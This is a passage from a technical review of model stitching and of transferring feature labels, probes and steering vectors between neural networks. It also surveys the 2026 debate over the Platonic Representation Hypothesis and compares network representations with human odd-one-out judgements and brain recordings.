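| SigLIP 2 into DINOv3 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
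| DINOv3 into SigLIP 2 | −5.5 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 into DINOv3 | 13.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| DINOv3 into DINOv2 | −0.9 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 2.1 |

Mai and colleagues write that DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 "consistently" beat their controls when stitched together, and the table supports this. Across all the pairs, the stitched model won 31 of 40 comparisons. The large gains at layer 6 are somewhat suspect, because three of the four controls there did worse than the intact models with a plain linear classifier. The DINOv2 control scored 41.5%, although a stitching layer that left the activations unchanged would have scored 46.7%. The control's stitching layer was evidently poorly trained, which makes the stitched model look better.

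CLIP did badly as a sender at the deeper layers and well as a receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards details that a stronger receiver cannot recover. That would be a problem for the relay argument, in which the weaker model is usually the sender.

A linear stitching layer between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 came within 4 points of the nonlinear one everywhere except at layer 2 with DINOv2 as the sender, where it reached 26.1% instead of 51.7%. The linear layer's performance matters for carrying labels across because many labelled features are directions in activation space, and a linear map turns a direction in one model into a direction in the other, which a nonlinear map generally does not do.

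### Maps between smaller and larger language models

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses affine maps to join the residual streams of a smaller and a larger language model from the same family. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, and each layer adds its output to it. The study used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families.

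For each pair, Chen and colleagues trained two affine maps together. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of the smaller and the larger model for the same token, $U$ the map up to the larger model and $D$ the map down. The loss is the average of

$$\lVert U(a)-b\rVert^2+\lVert D(b)-a\rVert^2+\lVert D(U(a))-a\rVert^2+\lVert U(D(b))-b\rVert^2$$

with each squared error averaged over the length of the list. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction, and the last two push each map to undo the other. Training used ordinary web text and no loss on the models' predictions, so the maps had no incentive to find strange activations that merely produce the right answer.

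The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, with the penalty relative to the intact receiver in brackets.

| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+0.85) | 4.21 (+0.61) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+0.31) | 3.35 (+0.28) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+0.92) | 2.73 (+0.21) |

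These losses are logarithmic, so a penalty of 0.92 means that the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls to about 40% of what it was. A penalty of 0.31 means it falls to 73%.

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' predictions as close to those of the originals. They call the two models' representation spaces "highly similar" in the abstract of the published version, but only "similar" in the preprint. The preprint's wording fits the results better, because none of the six stitched models predicted text better than the smaller model of its pair alone, and most did clearly worse. Only the stitch from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium came close to matching the smaller model.

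### Probes, steering vectors and dictionaries of features

Even an imperfect map may carry particular features well. Chen and colleagues tested this with three tools.

The first is a linear probe. If the probe computes $w\cdot a+c$ on the smaller model, the experimenter can apply it to the larger model by computing $w\cdot D(b)+c$, without training anything on labelled examples from the larger model. Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification datasets, probes transferred this way from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the 160M model. Probes that used only a few selected features also did better than chance on average, but they did poorly on the programming-language and human-language datasets until they were retrained.

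A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues made one for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They then gave 163 English prompts to Gemma 2 and measured how often it replied in the target language. Without steering, it almost never did. The table shows six of the languages.

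| Target language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

German and Spanish carry over well. For French, the borrowed vector works far better in the 9B model than the model's own, so the model's own vector is not always a fair upper limit. (Chen and colleagues cap the ratio of the two at 1, which counts French as a perfect transfer.)

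Greek is the most informative failure because it shows that the map can fail to carry across a feature that both models have. Each model has a direction that reliably makes it write Greek, but the map does not take the smaller model's direction to one that works in the larger model. Languages that are common in web text tended to transfer better, presumably because the maps were trained on more text in those languages. Steering towards other instructions, such as a particular format, gave weaker results.

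The third tool, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. People label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature in Pythia 70M, for instance, responds to geometric concepts. To use the smaller model's dictionary on the larger model, one maps the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, applies the autoencoder and maps the result back. Because the maps are affine, these three steps combine into a single new autoencoder for the larger model.

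The transferred dictionaries described the larger models much less well than the original dictionaries described the smaller ones. The share of variation left unexplained rose from 21% to 42% for Gemma, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. The transferred dictionaries were still good starting points for further training: on Pythia 160M, one reached high levels of explained variation with 30 to 50% less computation than a dictionary trained from random weights.

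Chen and colleagues compared how well structural and semantic features transferred. To tell them apart, they had a language model rewrite sentences so that the grammar stayed the same and the meaning changed completely. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version and as semantic if it was active in only some. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. This may be partly because the squared-error objective favours features that are often active, as structural features usually are.

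### Other families and later results

The language models in each of these pairs share a family and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The same is true of the pairs in two studies from 2026. *KLAS* (2026) stitched Llama 3.2 1B into Llama 3.2 3B and found that choosing where to join them by the similarity of their predictions worked better than choosing by layer count. The other study, discussed below, joined two Pythia models. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, use a linear transformation to relate the steering vectors of different language models.

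*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, September 2026) stitched together models from different families, joining a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. The conditions were favourable because the two models share a tokenizer and have the same number of layers and the same width. The stitching network was nonlinear, had 268.5 million parameters, and learned to match activations rather than to answer questions.

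On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, Pythia alone scored 65.3% and 81.0%, and RWKV alone scored 61.8% and 67.0%. With the first 5 layers from Pythia and the remaining 27 from RWKV, the stitched model scored 62.2% and 69.2%, which is not significantly different from RWKV alone. In the other direction, with the first 5 layers from RWKV, it scored 59.6% and 70.9%, which is 5.7 and 10.1 points below Pythia alone. Part of this drop is not due to the change of model family, since passing Pythia's own activations through the same stitching network and back into Pythia lowered its scores by 3.1 and 6.2 points.

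The stitched models did much worse on Wikipedia articles than on text like the instructions used to train the stitching network. Perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss, was 45.0 for Pythia stitched into RWKV, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered it to 21.7, so much of the gap came from the stitching network's narrow training data. Kotama and colleagues did not separate shared meaning from shared vocabulary, word position or grammar, so we cannot tell from the stitch which of these the two models share.

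The largest language model in these experiments is Gemma 2 9B, so they don't show how well a model of that size would stitch to one many times larger.

### The conditions of the relay argument

Suppose people have labelled the features of model A, and an affine map connects A to model B. The labels reliably describe B only if they were right in A, the map preserves each feature's role, and A represents the features that matter in B.

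Stitching cannot check the first condition, because the map transfers a feature equally well whether its label is right or wrong. If a feature that people labelled "dishonest answer" actually responds to an apologetic tone, the transferred feature will probably respond to tone as well. Transfer can also add new errors to those in the original labels. If the label is wrong on 10% of inputs in A and the transferred reading differs from the original on another 10%, the reading in B can be wrong on as many as 20%.

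The second condition is easier to test, and it sometimes fails. The shifted-label experiment with handwritten digits showed that a stitch can change what a feature stands for. Matching activations for the same input, without labels, guards against that failure but not others. Chen and colleagues transferred a feature that turns off an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. The transferred feature still turned off a head, but it also turned on a different one.

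A good numerical fit doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the mapped activations either. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction. When they replaced the 410M model's activations with mapped ones, it answered only 0.3% of questions correctly, down from 8.8%. Rescaling the mapped activations to their normal size raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Reinserting the model's own activations changed nothing, so the replacement procedure itself did not cause the drop.

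This small study tested only one pair of models, and the intact receiver answered only about 35 of 396 questions correctly. The cosine similarity may also overstate how accurate the map is. Kotama and colleagues found that a constant part, the same for every token, made up 65% of the squared size of their shared representation. If Pythia's activations also have a large constant part, a map could score a high cosine similarity while getting much of the token-specific information wrong. The result is good evidence that a high cosine similarity is not enough, but weak evidence that the two models are incompatible, because a different objective might have worked better.

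A map that works perfectly for whole activations may still not match individual features. One dictionary might describe the activation (1, 1) as a single feature along the diagonal, and another as two features, one along each axis. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but a label for the diagonal feature fits neither of the other two. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement on whole activations "translation" and agreement on individual features "concept consistency". In its experiments, training for either one did not reliably produce the other. An experimenter who wants to transfer labels therefore has to test the features themselves, for example by checking that a transferred steering vector has the expected effect.

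### Features that the smaller model lacks

The third condition is the hardest to meet when B is the more capable model. Suppose that A can predict whether a program will run, and that B can also detect whether it has a security flaw. A could stitch into B with no penalty on the first task, and all of A's labels could be correct and survive the transfer without covering security flaws. As with coarse and fine-grained tasks, agreement on one distinction can hide disagreement on another. A supervisor who cannot find security flaws has no labelled examples to test for the missing distinction. Stitching B into A doesn't reveal it either, since A may not use whatever else B represents.

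For the affine maps between language models, one can work out exactly what the transferred labels miss. The map down multiplies the larger model's activation $b$ by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant. Every transferred feature depends on $b$ only through this product, so for any change $\delta$ with

$$\delta P=0$$

all the transferred features give the same reading for $b$ and $b+\delta$. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers per token and GPT-2 small has 768, so there are at least 256 independent directions in which the larger model's activations can change without affecting a single transferred label. The larger model's later layers may well respond to such a change.

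One can estimate how much this matters on ordinary text by mapping the larger model's activations down and back up, then running the rest of the larger model on the result. Chen and colleagues found that this raised the next-token loss by only 0.04 for GPT-2 medium but by 0.30 for Gemma 2 9B. A small increase is somewhat reassuring, but losing a rare feature may barely change the average. If losing a feature raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0005, and that feature could still be the one a supervisor most needs to see.

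The round trip also never runs any of GPT-2 small's layers. It shows that 768 numbers can hold most of the information GPT-2 medium uses to predict text, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small computes the same things or that anyone has labelled them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific semantic features. If so, the missing labels would be concentrated in subjects that B represents in more detail than A. Continuing to train the transferred dictionary on B can uncover some of these features, but they have no labels, so people would still have to work out what each one responds to.

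## Whether the features networks share are features people use

When an experimenter transfers feature labels from one model to another, some of the second model's features remain unlabeled. Finding out what those features respond to would be much easier if the features networks share were mostly ones people already use. There is a serious argument that they are, and several groups have checked parts of it against measurements of people.

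### Why good learners might agree

Animals with feathers usually also have beaks and lay eggs, so a learner that groups them together as birds can see a feather and predict the beak and the eggs. Grouping animals by the amount of green in the background would let it predict very little. The world is full of regularities like this, and any system that has to do many different tasks with limited resources gains by using them. People and large neural networks are both such systems. They should therefore end up with many of the same distinctions, because others work less well.

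This argument can also give a reason to doubt that networks share features only because they were all trained by gradient descent. If networks with different designs, data and training objectives share features with each other and with human brains, the world they have in common explains this better than the training procedure does.

The best-known version is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different data, including different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, the shadows are the photographs and sentences used to train networks. The hypothesis adds a cause to the Anna Karenina scenario by proposing that successful networks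 are alike because their common representation reflects the world.

Huh and colleagues suggest that three pressures lead networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow. Only the pressure to handle many tasks clearly applies to people as well. A solution that is simple for a neural network may not be simple for a brain, so the bias towards simplicity could make networks' representations more like one another without making them more like people's.

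### Stitching and shared neighbours

Some of the older evidence that Huh and colleagues cite comes from stitching. They take Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments to show that a network trained on ImageNet and one trained on Places can be aligned with good performance, but that is a fair description only of the early layers. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who stitched self-supervised networks, and Merullo and colleagues, who used a single linear map to connect a vision network to a language model well enough for the language model to caption pictures.

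Smith and colleagues reply that a stitch needs only well-separated clusters in the sender's activations, and that even clusters of noise are enough. This weakens any evidence that depends on a trained stitching layer. The objection applies less to a result by Moschella and colleagues, which Huh and colleagues also cite, because it used no trained stitching layer that could learn to pair clusters with answers. Moschella and colleagues described each item by its similarities to other items rather than by its raw activations, and an encoder trained on English then worked with a decoder trained on French.

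Huh and colleagues' own experiments don't use stitching. They give two networks the same $m$ items, list each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, and measure how much the lists overlap:

$$s=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\big|$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in network A. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other, while the weaker ones varied. For Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models also shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that 16% of neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

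Such a score requires little agreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two networks are given 1,000 pictures in 20 categories of 50, with $k=10$. Both keep each category together but otherwise arrange the pictures in unrelated ways. In each network, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are then a random draw from the other 49 in its category, so the expected overlap is 10/49, or about 0.20. Two entirely unrelated networks would be expected to score 10/999, or about 0.01.

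So agreement on 20 categories is enough to produce a score above 0.16, even if one network recognises the categories by shape and the other by a faint pixel pattern. The Wikipedia images do not fall into neat categories, so this does not explain the actual score, but it shows that Smith and colleagues' objection also applies, in a milder form, to neighbour scores. The two networks agree about which pictures belong together, but the score cannot identify the cue that either of them uses.

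### The 2026 dispute over similarity scores

In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić asked in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* how high similarity scores would be if there were no relationship to find. Some scores can still be high. If two networks each produce $d$ independent random numbers for each of $n$ items, their linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, so wider networks score higher even when they have nothing in common. With 1,000 items, the score is about 0.09 for networks that produce 100 numbers per item and 0.5 for networks that produce 1,000.

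Deeper networks also have more chances of getting a high score by chance, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items in one network, so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and recomputing the whole score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold $c$ that chance alone rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

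$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{s-c}{1-c}\Big)$$

After this correction, the apparent convergence in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. The networks' neighbours still overlapped, but the distances between those neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had also found only a very weak trend with CKA.

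You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied in September that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two networks' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. This overlap also survived calibration and generally grew with model capacity. When they required distances to match as well, agreement weakened both locally and globally. They conclude that relationships converge at every scale, but that distances converge much less.

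In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputed parts of both papers. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the supposedly global measure is mostly local. Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend when it calibrates a maximum over layers. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

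In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger sets of items unless $k$ grows in proportion. The same happens in the hypothetical example with 20 categories. With 10,000 pictures in categories of 500, the overlap at $k=10$ falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and raising $k$ to 100 brings it back to 0.20. Koepke and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute it at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, which makes the test finer. Both explanations can be right. In the example, the larger set makes the test finer, and the overlap falls because the two networks agree only on the categories.

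The outcome of this dispute matters for carrying labels between models. Two representations can have identical neighbour lists and still be related by a curved map that no affine stitching layer can reproduce. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* derives its limit on stitching error from kernel alignment, which compares all the pairwise similarities. The growth of this stronger kind of agreement is still in doubt.

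### Where people enter the argument

None of these comparisons between networks includes people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that Huh and colleagues mention brains only briefly, as additional support. Their mathematical argument does not involve people either, but it shows what one would have to assume to include them.

Huh and colleagues imagine a world made of separate events, which a learner observes through photographs, text or some other medium. The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such learner arranges its representation $f$ so that

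$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}+\text{constant}$$

where the probabilities describe how often observations occur together. If thunder is four times as likely near lightning as it is in general, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4. Now suppose that every event has exactly one photograph and one description, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for photographs as for descriptions, so a network trained on images and a network trained on text arrive at the same similarities.

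A person would arrive at the same representation only if human senses recorded the same events without losing anything and human learning tracked the same statistic. Human vision does not meet the first condition. In the two-bit example, the pixels record the faint pattern $v$ but the eye does not, so two networks trained on pixels could both represent similarities that depend on $v$ and that a person cannot see. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof needs lossless observations. They suggest that otherwise a representation with less information will match a richer one only up to a limit that depends on what the two inputs have in common and on the capacity of the models. By that reasoning, networks and people should share distinctions that both can observe, but networks may also share distinctions that people cannot observe.

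Huh and colleagues compared their results for colour with human perception. They derived one set of similarities between colours from how often the colours occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs, and another from language models. Both sets roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances correspond to differences people perceive.

This is evidence of agreement with people, though the cause is less clear. Camera makers chose red, green and blue sensors to suit human colour vision, and people who see in colour wrote the text. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out more generally, in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, that all the available data come from human-specific conditions on Earth. Shared structure may therefore reflect those conditions rather than reality itself. Huh and colleagues suggest that researchers may also prefer to build systems that resemble human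 reasoning, which could make current models more humanlike than they had to be.

These points count against the claim about reality, but they support the inference that the shared features are ones people use. If photographers chose what to photograph and writers chose what to mention, networks trained on their photographs and text have a good chance of learning human distinctions. This reasoning does not apply to data that people did not select or describe, such as raw sensor readings.

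Even where the structures match, it can be unclear what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow the "disjunction problem" from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If an internal state occurs when a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in bad light, its correlations alone do not settle whether it represents dogs or something broader, such as dogs and badly lit horses. The cows on grass raise the same problem. Landau and Keren recommend looking at how later parts of the network use the state. Stitching does involve later layers, but their input passes through a newly trained map, so success does not necessarily show how the sender used the state.

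Bangachev and colleagues propose a more concrete account of what networks share, in which each object has a small set of attributes and networks represent the object roughly as a weighted sum of them. When they used sparse autoencoders to extract such features from different models, the features were often more alike across models than the original activations were. People should find attributes like "has fur" easy to label, but the proposal doesn't require attributes to be things people notice, so the faint pattern would also count as one. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. Agreement may therefore be weakest for unusual subjects, where a supervisor is most likely to need help.

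### Shared dimensions and the human visual cortex

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested directly whether the features that networks share are also present in human brains. They used 872 photographs that eight people had viewed while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded activity across each person's visual cortex.

They broke each network layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each of these dimensions they computed two scores:

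$$\text{universality}_d=\operatorname{median}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,m}),\qquad \text{brain similarity}_d=\operatorname{mean}(b_{d,1},\dots,b_{d,8})$$

Here $r_{d,j}$ is how well a linear regression on another network's activations predicts dimension $d$ on new photographs, and $b_{d,p}$ is how well a regression on person $p$'s brain activity predicts it. Universality is thus close to direct matching, one dimension at a time. The regressions use no classification labels, so the mapping cannot be trained to pair clusters with correct answers.

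The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores in four sets of networks. Dimensions along which networks vary more are more likely to be shared, so the last column removes the effect of a dimension's rank by variability.

| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation, adjusted for order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
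| 19 designs trained on ImageNet | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correlations for trained networks fit the shared-world argument, and they held in every layer and for each of the eight people. But the correlation was highest for untrained networks, so it cannot by itself be evidence that learners converge on human features. Better evidence is that brain activity predicted the most widely shared dimensions of trained networks much better than the shared dimensions of untrained ones.

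The untrained networks also show that networks can have closely matching features that are not especially brain-like. Some of the untrained networks' dimensions appear in every network in the set because of how random filters respond to natural photographs, but these dimensions match the brain relatively poorly.

Most dimensions of the trained networks were neither shared with other networks nor similar to the brain. Chen and Bonner report that reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. They conclude that a small core of universal representations accounts for most of the resemblance between artificial and biological vision.

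A few dimensions may account for most of the resemblance that measures comparing networks with brains detect, but not for most of what the brain represents. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that information about natural scenes is spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of neural dimensions, and that people share these dimensions. Methods that focus on the few most prominent dimensions miss the vast majority of this information, so a good match on ten dimensions leaves most of the human visual code uncompared.

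The visual cortex also responds to edges and textures that people never name, so a feature that matches it may not match a human concept. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) provides more direct evidence about concepts. It broke the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measured how consistently each one reappeared across models. The dimensions that reappeared most consistently were the easiest for people to interpret, and they mostly separated one category of object from another. Dimensions specific to one model were harder to interpret and more related to low-level visual properties. The shared dimensions also better predicted human judgements of similarity and activity in the part of the macaque brain that responds to objects.

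This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone hoping to label features. However, the model-specific dimensions contribute just as much to each model's overall geometry, and a dimension's universality depends on which models are compared. The Taskonomy networks, each trained on a different visual task, all had low universality compared with the rest. Among them, tasks about meaning produced more universal dimensions than tasks about geometry. If researchers mostly trained networks to measure depth or find surfaces, different dimensions might count as universal.

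Ramidi and Scharp review evidence for language that compares models with brains, without testing which features the models share. In one study, He and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while people listened to stories, and compared its word-by-word similarities with those in two language models. The average correlations were only 0.057 and 0.086, with the higher value for the model that takes context into account. Ryskina and colleagues found three brain regions that respond consistently to a concept whether it appears as a sentence, a group of words or a picture. The representations of 15 language and vision-language models aligned significantly with these regions. Comparing models with these regions comes closer to comparing concepts than using visual cortex does, but a statistically significant alignment can still be weak.

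### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

The faint pixel pattern in the two-bit example has a real counterpart. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation for why the tiny alterations used in adversarial training fool ordinary classifiers. It argues that ordinary datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well but that a tiny alteration can reverse. Training only for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them. On this view, a network fooled by an altered image is responding correctly to a pattern that people don't see.

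To test whether networks use features that people don't, one can alter a photograph of a dog very slightly until a network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person it still shows a dog. If a new network trained on many such images can recognise ordinary cats, it must have learned from the alterations, since nothing else in the images goes with the labels. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments showed that networks can learn to classify ordinary images this way, using only non-robust features, which are useful patterns that small alterations can change. Networks also share these features, because one network can learn from alterations that change another's classifications.

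Ilyas and colleagues call these features "incomprehensible to humans" because they are brittle. If a small alteration reverses a pattern without changing people's answers, that shows people aren't using the pattern, but it could still be a concept they can label.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, replied that the patterns are less general than they seem. They tested non-robust features in three kinds of self-supervised training: contrastive learning, filling in masked parts of images, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. These features had worked well for supervised classifiers but were of little use in all three, whereas robust features and those in natural images transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

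This supports a careful version of the shared-world argument, in which the features people are most likely to use are those that persist despite large changes in how a network learns. It also suggests that stitching two supervised classifiers, the usual pair, is least informative about people, because those networks could well share a non-robust feature. Stitching a self-supervised sender to a supervised receiver is a better test. However, Li and colleagues found that small alterations still easily fooled self-supervised encoders trained only on robust features, so removing the patterns that people overlook did not make the networks see as people do.

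A low stitching penalty cannot show whether two classifiers share a brittle pattern of this kind or one of the widely recurring dimensions that people find easy to interpret. Evidence that people use the same features therefore has to come from studying people. The brain recordings and human judgements provide some evidence of this for a limited set of visual features. For any other feature, researchers have to test whether people can perceive and use it.

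## Tests that compare networks with people directly

Several tests replace one of the two networks with people, or with data from people. Researchers have asked people which objects belong together, shown them images that a network represents identically, fed recordings of brain activity into a network, and tried to teach people concepts extracted from a network.

### Odd-one-out judgements

Hebart and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 1.46 million judgements from 5,301 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. The candelabra is the obvious choice from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Each choice shows which two objects a person considers most alike, so many choices together reveal the distinctions people draw without anyone having to name them.

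Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, took sets of three images and compared a network's activations for each pair. They counted the image left out of the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. The best possible score is about 67.2%, because people often disagree about the same three images.

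A network's accuracy on ImageNet was only weakly correlated (0.10) with its agreement with people about which objects are alike. Training data and objective affected this agreement, but size and architecture made essentially no difference. Better classifiers did score higher when the right answers came from the broad groups of CIFAR-100 instead of from people, so they are better at separating labelled categories but no closer to human judgments of similarity.

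Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a linear map on some of the human judgements and tested it on objects left out of the training. The map works much like a stitching layer, but it connects a network to human judgements instead of to another network. The best networks reached 60 to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Training sets for the image-and-text networks ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images with little effect on the score, so more data alone may not close the gap. Distinctions involving food and animals were easy to recover, and those involving sports or royal objects were harder. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not try a nonlinear map, which might recover more.

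Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people to locate the disagreement (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024). The table shows how often networks picked the same image as the majority of people, before and after fine-tuning on humanlike judgements. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

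| Images in the triplet | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Chosen to test where a category ends | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the networks matched people most closely at category boundaries. For broadly different categories, one vision transformer trained as a classifier did barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older general-purpose models that accept images, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better.

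These results help answer the objection that human-made labels bring human categories into a stitching experiment. A network can learn from labels what counts as a lizard, but not that lizards are more like fish than fruit.

To fine-tune the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted an affine map from one large network to human judgements, used the mapped network to generate judgements about ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to match those judgements. The fine-tuned networks could score higher than individual people on the first kind of triplet because the target was the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The networks also became more like one another, but they had all been trained to match the same generated judgements, so this is weak evidence that humanlike networks converge in general.

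Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same task to compare individual features. They described each object by a short list of non-negative numbers, fitted to predict which image is the odd one out. The fit produced 68 dimensions from 4.7 million human judgements and 70 from 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food-related, while more of the network's were visual, such as "round" or "green", or mixed the two. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, and the two full sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55.

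Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions, and many of the dimensions seemed easy to interpret. Standard checks supported the labels; for instance, images generated to maximise a dimension looked as its label would suggest. But the labels fitted less well when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with people's own. A dimension related to animals had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. An experimenter who transferred the label "animal" from this network to another would transfer the error too.

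People and the network often made the same choice using different dimensions. In the two-bit example, where every square carries pattern 1, a person who groups images by shape and a network that groups them by the faint pattern always agree on the odd one out. An experimenter therefore has to change the images to find out which cue each one uses, because high agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't show this.

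### Showing people what a network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph, as in Athanasiadis and colleagues' stitching test. The resulting image may look quite different from the photograph. They call it a model metamer, after the term for stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people. They then asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories, where guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

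In this test, a person must respond to the photograph and its generated partner in the same way, as the receiver must in that stitching test. The human version needs no stitching layer, because the person names a category. It is also coarser, since a person passes by choosing the right category out of 16, whereas Athanasiadis and colleagues compare whole lists of probabilities.

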